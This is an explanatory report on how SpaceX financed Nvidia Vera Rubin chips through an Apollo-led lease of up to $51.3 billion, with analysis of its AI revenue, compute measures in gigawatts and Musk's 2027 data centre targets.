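# What SpaceX plans to do with the Nvidia chips bought with its $40 billion of debt

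## SpaceX's AI business and the chips it buys

SpaceX is an American company that launches rockets and sells internet access through its Starlink satellites. Since February 2026 it has also developed and hosted artificial intelligence. On 25 October 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the company had raised $40 billion of debt to buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most of the computing in AI data centres. *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports a second post, in which Musk said the money would cover chips arriving in the first half of 2027.

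SpaceX plans to use the chips in data centres on the ground during 2027. No public document assigns this batch to a site or a user. When SpaceX's executives have discussed the company's computing as a whole, they have favoured renting it to outside customers over training SpaceX's own Grok models. But Musk has also announced a very large Grok training cluster for the same months, and he thinks a Grok product may end up using most of the company's computing.

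The October post mentions only GPUs, but it is safe to infer that they are Nvidia's. Musk said on the August earnings call that SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia's hardware (transcript, SpaceX, 2026).

### How a rocket company came to own AI data centres

SpaceX acquired the data centres when it bought xAI, the company Musk started in 2023 to build the Grok models. Work on Colossus, xAI's data centre project in Memphis, Tennessee, began in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). SpaceX announced the purchase on 2 February 2026, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). It paid mostly in stock, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, as reported in The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

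SpaceX justified the purchase to investors by arguing that reusable rockets and mass-produced satellites would let it put AI computing into orbit cheaply and fast. That reason, given in the *S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, had little to do with Memphis. SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 and raised about $85.7 billion after costs, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026).

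xAI built Colossus to train Grok, and the factsheet SpaceX prepared for its listing still led with training, calling the company the first to deploy "coherent, gigawatt-scale AI training clusters". In the second quarter of 2026, however, SpaceX began leasing Colossus capacity to other AI developers, including Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the Anthropic lease as a way to make money from dormant capacity, which suggests that SpaceX had more computing capacity than Grok could use. Musk was reluctant at first to rent out capacity, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, but by the summer the AI unit was also in talks with Microsoft.

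Leases brought in most of SpaceX's AI revenue in the second quarter of 2026. AI revenue had barely changed over the previous half-year, from $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. It rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, after the leases started. SpaceX attributed $1.6 billion of new revenue in that quarter to the leases, or about nine-tenths of the rise.

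SpaceX's revenue was $14.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $18.7 billion in all of 2025. AI brought in $7.56 billion of the quarter's revenue, just over half. Connectivity, which is mostly Starlink, brought in $5.25 billion and the space business $1.77 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The AI segment, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence", went from an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter to a profit of $431 million in the third.

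The third-quarter figure is a less clean measure of renting than the second-quarter one. A Chinese-language account of the results and the earnings call, 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), puts $7.02 billion of the AI revenue under solutions and infrastructure, up from $359 million a year before. It attributes the growth to new cloud contracts, the purchase of the AI coding company Cursor, and wider use of Grok, but does not say how much each contributed. SpaceX's filing also does not identify its customers' industries, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) points out. Renting is very probably still the largest source of the revenue, since it was the largest before SpaceX bought Cursor and more leases have begun since.

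In the third quarter, SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants) was $16.44 billion, more than twice the AI segment's revenue. At that pace, $40 billion would last a little over seven months.

### From one GPU to a cluster

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, and running it takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so they can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor, or CPU, quickly runs a few streams of varied instructions. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, with stacks of very fast memory beside them so that they are rarely idle for lack of data.

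No single GPU can hold or train a leading model, so Nvidia sells its largest systems by the rack. Each rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, connected by a network called NVLink that is fast enough for software to treat the GPUs almost as one machine. Data centre operators then join hundreds or thousands of racks into a cluster with a second, slower network.

How good that second network has to be depends on the job. In training, each group of GPUs processes a different portion of the data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The groups then combine their corrections, update the model and repeat the process many thousands of times. Groups that finish early have to wait for the slowest one, so a poor connection between racks leaves expensive chips idle. Developers therefore want a training cluster in one building, or in a few nearby buildings linked by a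 lot of fibre.

Inference, which means running the finished model for users, places fewer limits on where the chips are. One copy of a model usually fits within a rack, and copies serving different customers don't need to exchange data, so they can be in different states.

Training and inference overlap. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a huge number of attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and making those attempts is inference. Both also use the same hardware. An operator can easily switch a cluster wired for training to inference, but combining scattered inference sites for a large training run is much harder. An order for Nvidia racks is therefore almost no guide to how they will be used. The network around them is a better guide, but it doesn't show whether SpaceX or a customer will use them, because SpaceX also rents out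 computing for training.

### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

Companies now measure a data centre's size by the electricity it draws. The number of GPUs is a poor measure, because a new GPU may do many times the work of an old one and draw several times the power. A gigawatt of compute is computing equipment that draws a gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts, at full load.

Measuring capacity in gigawatts is also practical, since power is often harder to obtain than chips. According to 金融界, Musk said on the October call that electricity, cooling and infrastructure limit expansion more than the chips themselves do. But gigawatts don't measure computing output, and a gigawatt of 2027 chips will do far more computing than a gigawatt of the H100s that Nvidia was selling in 2023.

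SpaceX uses its own measure of computing capacity in gigawatts, called "nameplate compute". It multiplies the number of installed GPUs by the all-in power draw of each, which includes the GPU's share of the surrounding equipment but excludes cooling and the building's other loads. By this measure SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, up from 1 gigawatt three months earlier and 0.4 a year earlier. The figure is the power the installed chips would draw if all of them ran at full capacity, so it doesn't show how much they are actually used.

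IT power, the measure that outside analysts tend to prefer, is the load of the servers, storage and network gear in a data centre. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 1.29 gigawatts of IT load and 670,000 AI chips at the Memphis complex in September. That is slightly below SpaceX's own number, despite the later date, but the methods differ enough that the gap probably isn't meaningful.

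Total site power includes the IT load plus cooling, transformer losses and other uses on the site. For a modern liquid-cooled site, 10 to 30 per cent on top of the IT load is a reasonable allowance, so 1.4 gigawatts of nameplate compute would need about 1.5 to 1.8 gigawatts of supply.

Confusing these measures can cause errors much larger than 30 per cent. On a call in August, Musk gave two targets for the end of 2027: computing capacity closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5, and 20 gigawatts of power and cooling. Only the first target refers to chips. SpaceX plans to build far more power and cooling than its GPUs will need, because it reasons that GPUs are the expensive part and should never sit unused for lack of either.

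### GB300 and Vera Rubin

Two generations of Nvidia hardware matter for the $40 billion. GB300 is the one SpaceX was installing in 2026. It pairs Nvidia's Grace CPU with a GPU called Blackwell Ultra, the successor to the Blackwell GPU in the older GB200. Vera Rubin comes next, with a Vera CPU and a Rubin GPU, and it is the system SpaceX has named for most of its 2027 expansion. (SpaceX will also install Vera CPUs without GPUs, for the work of Grok-based software agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads*.)

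The power figures below are approximate, especially those for Vera Rubin, because customers can run it at a lower or higher power setting. The last two rows were calculated by division.

| | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, counted as packages | 72 | 72 |
| GPUs, counted as pieces of silicon | 144 | 144 |
| CPUs | 36 | 36 |
| Power of one GPU alone | up to 1.4 kW | about 1.8 to 2.3 kW |
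| Power of the rack | about 130 to 140 kW | about 190 to 230 kW |
| Rack power per GPU | about 1.8 to 1.9 kW | about 2.6 to 3.2 kW |
| GPUs in one gigawatt of racks | about 515,000 to 555,000 | about 315,000 to 380,000 |

Rack power per GPU is the row to use for converting gigawatts into a number of chips, because a GPU cannot run without its share of the CPUs, switches and pumps. As a rough check, Epoch AI's estimate for Memphis of 1.29 gigawatts for 670,000 chips works out to 1.9 kilowatts per chip.

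GPUs can be counted by package or by the pieces of silicon inside. A technician handles a package as one GPU, but in both generations it contains two large pieces of computing silicon joined together. Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting the pieces of silicon. In 2026 it went back to counting packages and called the same rack the NVL72. Comparing GPU counts from announcements that use different conventions gives a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

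Musk doesn't say whether his chip counts refer to packages or to individual pieces of silicon, but the power figures strongly suggest that he counts GB300s as packages. According to 凤凰网's account of his posts, the Colossus 2 complex was running 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 GPUs in late September, and three more lots of 220,000 GB300s were to follow by the end of December, for a total of about 1.2 million. If these are packages, they draw roughly 2.2 to 2.3 gigawatts, and the older Colossus 1 adds perhaps 0.3. The combined power is at the low end of the 2.5 to 3 gigawatts that Musk predicted in October for the end of the year. If they were pieces of silicon, the total would be only about 1.4 gigawatts, which SpaceX already had in June.

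His Vera Rubin numbers probably count packages too. The Grok training cluster he announced in October is due to have 440,000 Vera Rubin units by the end of June 2027. If those are packages, the cluster would have about 6,100 racks and 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, roughly as much as the whole company had running in the middle of 2026.

It is unclear which of the two generations the $40 billion will buy. Musk said in October that SpaceX would add about 200,000 GB300s a month for the rest of 2026 and keep up that pace into 2027, but also that Rubin would make up most of what it installs in 2027. Chips that arrive between January and June would come during the changeover. The mix affects any estimate of scale because a gigawatt of GB300 racks holds about 50% more GPUs than a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks.

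## What the financing reports say the money will buy

On 1 December 2026 SpaceX signed a lease for up to $51.3 billion of equipment, up from the $40 billion in Musk's post. The lessor is run by an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, an American asset manager. The equipment is from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation and is meant for data centres on the ground. Deliveries should start in the first half of 2027. The financing terms give little indication of which data centres will get the equipment or who will use it.

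### From $40 billion to $51.3 billion

The Financial Times reported on 6 October that SpaceX planned to raise $40 billion for Nvidia chips in a financing led by Apollo, according to KSL's *SpaceX seeks $40 billion financing led by Apollo to buy Nvidia chips*. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the proposed split at about $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default. The bond manager Pimco was considering taking a share. The talks were at an early stage, and the newspaper did not expect them to close until 2027.

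SpaceX signed a binding commitment letter with an Apollo-managed entity on 24 October, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of SpaceX's regulatory filing. Musk described the deal as "closed" in a post the next day, which was slightly premature because the two sides had not yet signed the lease or fixed the interest rate. SpaceX aimed to complete the deal by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026).

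Apollo and the investment bank Goldman Sachs then raised the money. As of 18 November, the plan was to sell $40.2 billion of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from particular assets, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026). Two days later, the firms priced about $44 billion of notes after enlarging the sale to meet investor demand, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026).

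The November announcement also named Vera Rubin as the hardware, which Musk had not specified in October. SpaceX will presumably need other money for the GB300s it plans to keep installing in early 2027.

SpaceX published the final terms in a filing on 4 December. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) describes the filing in detail. The headline sums differ partly because they measure different things.

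| Date in 2026 | Event | Sum | What the sum measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Press report of talks | about $40 billion | Loans and bonds that SpaceX was seeking |
| 26 October | SpaceX discloses the commitment letter | about $40 billion | Principal that SpaceX would repay through its rent |
| 20 November | Apollo and Goldman Sachs price the notes | about $44 billion | Money from investors |
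| 4 December | SpaceX discloses the signed lease | up to $51.3 billion | Full price of the equipment |

These are almost certainly one deal. Under the December terms, SpaceX pays 15% of the equipment's price itself, or about $7.7 billion if the lessor buys everything. That leaves about $43.6 billion to finance, which matches the $44 billion of notes after rounding. Apollo is behind every version, and the October, November and December reports all say the leases will start in the first half of 2027. Not every report treats them as one deal. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) calls the December lease "another large funding channel". Counting the three financings since late October separately would give a total of $135 billion.

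The value of the hardware grew because Apollo and Goldman Sachs sold about $4 billion more in notes than they had planned, and because SpaceX agreed to an upfront payment that the October terms did not include. The new maximum is about 28% above the figure in Musk's post, but the lessor may buy less.

EconoTimes also mentions a $32.1 billion SpaceX bond sale, backed by Nvidia systems, which it describes as separate. Creditors had sought limits on that sale. It may be the senior part of the same $44 billion, since it is close in size to the $30 billion of investment-grade debt in the October reports. If it is separate, SpaceX has considerably more chip financing than the Apollo lease.

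### Who lends and who owns the chips

Investors bought notes to help fund GPUs that the Apollo-managed lessor will own, so SpaceX did not borrow the $44 billion directly. SpaceX hands over 15% of the price of each batch before the lessor buys it. The lessor pays the suppliers in full, then rents the batch to SpaceX for about five years.

Funds and affiliates of Apollo and Goldman Sachs committed the financing, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026). BlackRock, Goldman's asset management arm and accounts that KKR advises made the anchor commitments, which are large early pledges that help a sale go through. Some of the notes are senior and others are subordinated. Senior noteholders get paid first, so subordinated noteholders take the first losses and normally earn a higher rate in return.

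For each batch, SpaceX pays the lessor one-nineteenth of the financed cost every quarter, plus interest at a weighted average of about 8.28% a year. Second Order by TKN estimates that these payments will total about $3.2 billion a quarter once every batch is running, of which $2.3 billion is principal. That is about 42% of what SpaceX's whole AI segment took in during the third quarter. Electricity, buildings and staff cost extra. *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (Faisal, 2026) puts the rent for the first full year at roughly $12.5 billion and total interest at about $9 billion, so SpaceX would pay around $60 billion in all for the $51.3 billion of equipment.

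Once SpaceX has made all its payments, it can buy the chips for a nominal sum. The lessor legally owns them for five years, but SpaceX is buying them in instalments, so Musk was fair to call the arrangement debt. SpaceX also keeps operational control of the equipment, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease in the largest AI equipment financing* (2026).

It is less clear what secures the notes. Apollo has described an "asset-based structure" that protects against losses, which most likely means that noteholders have a claim on the chips and on SpaceX's rent. The chips alone would be uncertain protection because, according to Faisal, the rating agency KBRA has questioned how much they would sell for in a forced sale. Faisal also reports that SpaceX owes the rent whatever condition the equipment is in. If so, the lenders are relying mainly on SpaceX to keep paying.

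### What Musk's posts establish

According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*, Musk was replying to Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who had warned that financing pressures and construction delays could leave AI computing capacity idle in 2027. Musk agreed but said SpaceX was an exception. He wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without "substantial revenue independent of AI data centers", but that SpaceX had an investment-grade rating and income from Starlink and launches.

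He says little in his posts about what the money will buy beyond GPUs arriving in the first half of 2027, though he added that it would not be "a major factor this quarter". SpaceX's filing gives broadly the same timing, although 每经网's *SpaceX拟与阿波罗达成约400亿美元GPU设备融资租赁协议* (2026) describes deliveries in batches starting in the first half of 2027, so some could arrive after June. The quarterly rent on a batch begins only when its lease does, so a late delivery would also postpone those payments.

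Musk also predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing. He counted more than 200 of them and said SpaceX would not acquire any, Stanciuc reported. SpaceX competes with these companies, so Musk benefits if lenders and customers believe his prediction. CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, was still able to borrow in early December, when it priced a $4.3 billion loan backed by GPUs. But if many smaller ones failed, their customers would be looking for capacity at about the time SpaceX's new chips came online. The prediction is therefore consistent with a plan to rent out the chips, but Musk did not commit to that or any other use.

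#### Callable debt

Musk said that most of the debt was callable, meaning that SpaceX can repay it before it falls due. This is useful because AI hardware ages quickly and nobody knows what renting a Vera Rubin GPU will cost in 2029. If the chips bring in enough money, SpaceX can repay the debt early and own them outright. It can also refinance at a lower interest rate. The coupons on SpaceX's own bonds average about 5.86%, according to Faisal, so refinancing the whole $43.6 billion at that rate would save about $1 billion in the first year.

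The December terms make early repayment much less attractive than Musk's description suggests. To end a lease early, SpaceX has to pay the outstanding balance plus a "make-whole" amount, which compensates the lender for interest it will no longer receive. This payment usually cancels most of the saving from refinancing at a lower rate. Bond traders do count debt with such a clause as callable, so Musk's description may be technically right.

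### Two other sums of similar size

SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expects capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. This is separate from the $40 billion of debt, which is for chips that arrive after the new year, although the amounts are similar and were reported within days of each other. The fourth-quarter money is for what SpaceX builds and installs before then, presumably including the GB300s due by the end of December.

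There could be a small overlap, because SpaceX has to pay its 15% before the lessor buys each batch. If the lessor buys the January deliveries in December, part of the $7.7 billion would leave SpaceX's accounts in 2026. The rest of the purchase may not appear as capital expenditure even in 2027, because companies usually report equipment acquired through a finance lease separately from cash spending on assets. SpaceX has not said how it will account for the lease.

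The other sum is the $25 billion of bonds that SpaceX sold in June 2026, mainly to refinance a bridge loan, which is a temporary loan used until a company can arrange longer-term borrowing. That loan would have matured in September 2027, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026). The sale therefore mostly replaced old debt and did not provide additional money for the 2027 chips.

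The June bonds are also a different kind of debt. SpaceX issued them itself, relying on ratings in the BBB tier (the lowest tier of investment grade) from all three major agencies. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* lists some that mature in 2056. The chip leases last about five years, because lenders who finance GPUs want to be repaid while the GPUs are still worth something.

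### What the terms can show about use

Cape Fear Advisors argued in October that an investment-grade rating on chip debt could be based on the borrower's credit standing, the contracts the chips will serve, or the supplier's credit. Of these, the contracts would reveal the most about how SpaceX will use the chips. If lenders had relied on a five-year contract with Anthropic, for example, SpaceX would have to use the chips to serve Anthropic. In its research on AI hardware, KBRA (2026) makes a related distinction between debt that relies on the ring-fenced cash flow of one project and debt that relies on lease payments and the hardware's resale value.

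The Apollo deal relies on lease payments from SpaceX, and no report mentions a customer contract as part of the security. Musk also credited the financing to revenue unrelated to AI data centres. If Starlink's revenue reassured lenders, they had less need to know who would use the GPUs.

SpaceX is paying 8.28% on the lease, about 2.4 percentage points more than on its ordinary bonds, so the lenders did not treat the two as equivalent. The subordinated notes and doubts about the chips' resale value probably each explain some of the gap. If Musk is right about the market, credit for AI projects had also tightened since June. These explanations apply whether Grok or a customer uses the chips.

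Other chip financings have been more specific about their purpose. In January 2026 Apollo (2026) announced that it was providing $3.5 billion towards a $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment, including GB200s, by a fund managed by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. The fund would lease the equipment to xAI for its second data centre, which Apollo said was for "ongoing model training and development of Grok". The new deal has a very similar structure. According to State Street's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a special-purpose company buys GPUs from the manufacturer and leases them to SpaceX for five years. Valor had apparently done a similar deal before. According to Ben's Bites' *SpaceX debt grew from $14B in 2024 to $23B in 2025*, which relays reporting by The Information, a $4.5 billion Valor lease accounted for part of the rise in SpaceX's debt during 2025, from $14 billion to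 about $23 billion.

Apollo (2026) instead named an outside user, Anthropic, when it announced in June that it was leading a $35 billion financing for AI hardware from the chip company Broadcom. The initial investment was to speed up the growth of Anthropic's computing capacity.

Apollo sometimes publicises the end user of the chips it finances, but this time it mentioned only SpaceX's "terrestrial compute buildout". SpaceX most likely wanted to keep its options open, though a customer may also have preferred to stay anonymous. A stated purpose would not have settled how the chips would be used. Within months of the January announcement about training Grok, SpaceX was leasing Colossus capacity to Anthropic, though possibly not on the chips in that announcement.

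SpaceX has not disclosed how many GPUs it will get or whether the lease restricts its right to let customers use the equipment. Such a restriction seems unlikely, given how much of its AI revenue already comes from renting out computing. The lease covers data centres "selected by" SpaceX, which could include buildings it doesn't own.

The rent is probably the best hint in the terms about how SpaceX will use the chips. SpaceX pays 15% of a batch's price before the lessor buys it, and from delivery it owes rent every quarter whether or not anyone is using the chips. That gives it a strong reason to find paying work for them quickly. But its existing customers and Starlink bring in enough revenue that it could use a large share of the new chips to train Grok for some months and still pay Apollo.

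## What SpaceX's executives say they will build

SpaceX's executives have not said where the leased Vera Rubin equipment will go, but in October 2026 Musk told investors that he expected SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2027, nearly eight times what it had installed at the end of September. Judging by his record on earlier data centre dates, SpaceX will probably build much of this, some of it months late. The leased equipment would supply only a minority of the 13 gigawatts. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that reaching that total would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone.

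### The August and October targets

Musk and Johnsen gave most of the targets on two earnings calls, on 4 August and 20 October 2026. Accounts of the first call give various August dates, but 4 August is the date on the company's transcript and in the notice that SpaceX (2026) published two weeks beforehand.

| | 4 August | 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2026 | over 2 GW | 2.5 to 3 GW |
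| Compute at the end of 2027 | closer to 10 GW than 5 | 13 GW or more, with 10 added during the year |
| Power and cooling | 20 GW in total by the end of 2027, with about 15 expected | 20 GW added during 2027 |
| Annualized revenue in December 2026 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Longer-term revenue | $1 trillion in 2030 | $500 billion to $1 trillion, annualized, by the end of 2027 |

The compute target for 2027 rose twice in eleven weeks. The first target, "closer to 10 than 5" gigawatts, could mean anything above 7.5. By 13 August Musk had told employees that SpaceX was aiming for 10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. In October he said that he was "highly confident" of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 and would be "surprised" by a total under 13. That total is 10 plus 3 gigawatts, the top of his range for the end of 2026. If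 SpaceX ends 2026 with 2.5 gigawatts, adding 10 would bring the total to 12.5.

These statements are best read as aims. SpaceX gave no formal guidance in August for the third quarter or for full-year 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). SpaceX's third-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists future compute, revenue run rate and the company's ability to obtain GPUs and power among the forward-looking statements that it may not achieve. Listed American companies routinely publish such warnings to limit their liability, so this one is not evidence that the executives privately doubt their numbers.

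### How fast SpaceX would have to build

SpaceX reported 0.6 gigawatts of nameplate compute at the end of September 2025 and 1.4 at the end of June 2026. It had 1.7 by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), but it would have to expand much faster to meet its targets.

| Period | Compute added | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
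| October 2025 to September 2026 | 1.1 GW | about 0.3 GW |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 0.3 GW | 0.3 GW |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (target) | 0.8 to 1.3 GW | 0.8 to 1.3 GW |
| 2027 (target) | 10 GW | 2.5 GW |

In 2027 SpaceX would have to add as much compute every six weeks as it added in the year to September 2026.

Part of the increase would come from the switch to Vera Rubin, because each GPU draws more power, but SpaceX would also have to install GPUs faster. At the current pace of about 200,000 a month, a year's worth of GB300s would draw about 4.5 gigawatts, and the same number of Vera Rubin GPUs would draw between 6.3 and 7.6. To reach 10 gigawatts with Vera Rubin alone, SpaceX would have to install roughly 260,000 to 320,000 a month, or more than three million in the year. The Decoder estimated in August that the target at that time could require more than two million.

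The 1.7 gigawatts may also overstate what was running in September. Epoch AI estimated 1.29 gigawatts for the Memphis complex that month, and Musk's count of the chips running at Colossus 2 in late September, plus Colossus 1, gives about 1.3 or 1.4 gigawatts. The gap between these figures and SpaceX's is close to the power used by one batch of 220,000 GB300s. SpaceX counts installed GPUs, so it may have included a batch that was not yet switched on. Nameplate compute is outside the audited accounts, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, but it is still useful for comparing quarters.

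On the October call, Johnsen also forecast a figure for the end of that month. Cape Fear Advisors compared three published transcripts of the call, and the forecast is nearly 2.2 gigawatts in two and nearly 2 in the third. The transcripts also differ on one of the monthly GB300 figures, which is 220,000 in two and 20,000 in the other. The lower number must be a mistake, since 20,000 GB300s would add only about 0.04 gigawatts.

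The capacity figure is harder to settle by arithmetic. Cape Fear Advisors thinks the installation rate fits "nearly 2" better. At the rack power of a GB300 system, however, another 200,000 to 220,000 GPUs would raise capacity from 1.7 gigawatts to about 2.1, halfway between the two versions. The replay SpaceX posted on X is the primary record of what Johnsen said. In either version he was forecasting the last eleven days of the month, so the 1.7 gigawatts for 30 September remains the latest reported figure.

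Some outside analysts think the 2027 target is achievable. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) wrote in *Elon Is Doing It Again* in November that 13 gigawatts was possible and that they had already identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity. They compared the 13 gigawatts with all the data centre capacity Google built between 1999 and 2026, which suggests how unusual success would be. Much work also remains between identifying a site and running GPUs on it.

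### Why Musk plans more power than he expects to get

In August, Musk called the 20 gigawatts of power and cooling a "tentative target" and said he did not think SpaceX would reach it. He wanted projects that would total 20 gigawatts if all of them finished by the end of 2027, but he assumed that about a quarter would run late, leaving about 15. If fewer run late, SpaceX will have some power plants ready before it needs them, which costs less than leaving GPUs idle.

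In August Musk was talking about a total of 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027. In October he raised this target too, planning to add 20 gigawatts during 2027 to what SpaceX would already have, according to 金融界.

SpaceX needed the increase because the 15 gigawatts that Musk expected in August might not have been enough. With the usual allowance for cooling and other site loads, 13 gigawatts of compute would require about 14 to 17 gigawatts of supply. If a quarter of the new 20 gigawatts ran late, SpaceX would still add 15 in 2027 and have about 18 in total, roughly 1 to 4 gigawatts more than it would need.

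Musk mentioned more than 20 gigawatts of actual compute in October, but as a "small possibility". He said the chance had previously been zero.

### The commitment to Nvidia

Musk said in August that SpaceX would build only on Nvidia's hardware because he considered Vera Rubin the best AI computer available and valued SpaceX's close partnership with Nvidia. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reported that SpaceX would build exclusively on Vera Rubin. In the transcript, however, Musk limits SpaceX to Nvidia as a supplier, not to Vera Rubin, so SpaceX can keep installing GB300s in 2027.

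SpaceX is also designing its own version of Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack for a satellite called Starmind. Musk expects it to be simpler and cheaper than the standard rack and wants to use it on the ground too. The redesign gives SpaceX another reason to stay with Nvidia.

Other large AI developers use more chip suppliers. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, and OpenAI has announced 6 gigawatts of capacity from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to The Decoder. SpaceX may not rely solely on Nvidia for long. It plans to produce its own chips in volume in 2028 through a project called Terafab, though that is too late to affect the hardware in the Apollo lease.

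Because SpaceX relies on one supplier, Nvidia's production limits its plans. Musk said in August that SpaceX had an "understanding" with Nvidia that it would get a "very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. He did not give a number or describe a contract. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's chip purchases for its 2027 targets would equal 29 to 58% of Nvidia's annualized revenue in October. Nvidia's largest direct customer accounted for 16%. Because Nvidia is growing, SpaceX's share of its 2027 sales would be lower than Cape Fear's percentages, but SpaceX would probably still have to become its largest customer.

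Musk has also been inconsistent about how scarce chips are. In August he said that memory, which every GPU needs, was the limiting factor for AI computing, with production growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. In October he said that power, cooling and infrastructure were more of a constraint than chips. Both statements could be true if Nvidia has promised SpaceX enough chips despite the shortage, but without those chips SpaceX couldn't use any spare power.

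### From $1 trillion in 2030 to $1 trillion in 2027

In August Musk said SpaceX had moved its internal forecast for reaching $1 trillion of revenue from 2031 to 2030. On the October call he said annualized revenue could be between $500 billion and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and called this a "crazy note".

The new date is three years earlier, but the new measure is easier to meet. Annualized revenue is the revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than what the company takes in over the year. If SpaceX's annualized revenue grew from $100 billion in December 2026 to $500 billion in December 2027, the company would take in roughly $250 billion to $300 billion during 2027.

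SpaceX would need about $8.3 billion of revenue in December to reach even the $100 billion annual rate. Its third-quarter revenue averaged about $4.9 billion a month, or about $58 billion a year. Johnsen expected all three businesses to grow, with cloud services contributing the most. Musk said in August that SpaceX would reach $100 billion even if it "basically did nothing", and in October the company still expected to do so.

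Musk's forecast for 2027 depends heavily on a price that he called a guess. In August he supposed that Vera Rubin chips would earn $30 to $50 a year for each watt of compute. He used the same range that month when he told employees that 10 gigawatts would bring in $300 billion to $500 billion a year. At 13 gigawatts, the range gives $390 billion to $650 billion. To make $1 trillion a year from AI, SpaceX would need to earn about $77 a watt on 13 gigawatts, or $50 a watt on the full 20 gigawatts that Musk thinks unlikely. Cape Fear Advisors puts SpaceX's current revenue at about $15 a watt. Vera Rubin should earn more than that because it does more computing with the same power, but earning three times as much would require rental prices to stay high while SpaceX and its competitors add a lot of capacity. Despite the August forecast, SpaceX's shares fell by as much as 11% after that month's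 results, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

The revenue goal is weak evidence of what SpaceX will earn, but it gives some idea of how Musk expects to use the chips. Training Grok brings in no money directly, so revenue on this scale would require paying users to use most of the capacity, either by renting it or through SpaceX's own products.

### How earlier Colossus targets turned out

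Musk beat his first target for Colossus. In May 2024 The Information reported that he had told investors he wanted a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs running by autumn 2025. He announced in September 2024 that Colossus was online, about a year early, after 122 days of work. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's power supplier, did not approve 150 megawatts for the site until that November, so xAI may not have been able to run all 100,000 GPUs at once in September. Musk also said Colossus would double to 200,000 GPUs within a few months, and it had by February 2025.

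Colossus 2 has been slower. In July 2025 Musk wrote that the first batch of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s would start going online there within weeks, but he gave no date for the whole batch. Colossus 2 had 550,000 of these chips running in late September 2026, about fourteen months later.

Musk missed a more specific target in 2026. In January he wrote that Colossus 2 was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. But SpaceX reported only 1 gigawatt for the whole company at the end of March. Subtracting the roughly 0.3 gigawatts at Colossus 1 leaves about 0.7 for Colossus 2. By the same subtraction, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 gigawatts at the end of June and 1.4 at the end of September. It probably reached 1.5 in October, six months late. If Musk was counting cooling and other site loads, the delay was about three to five months.

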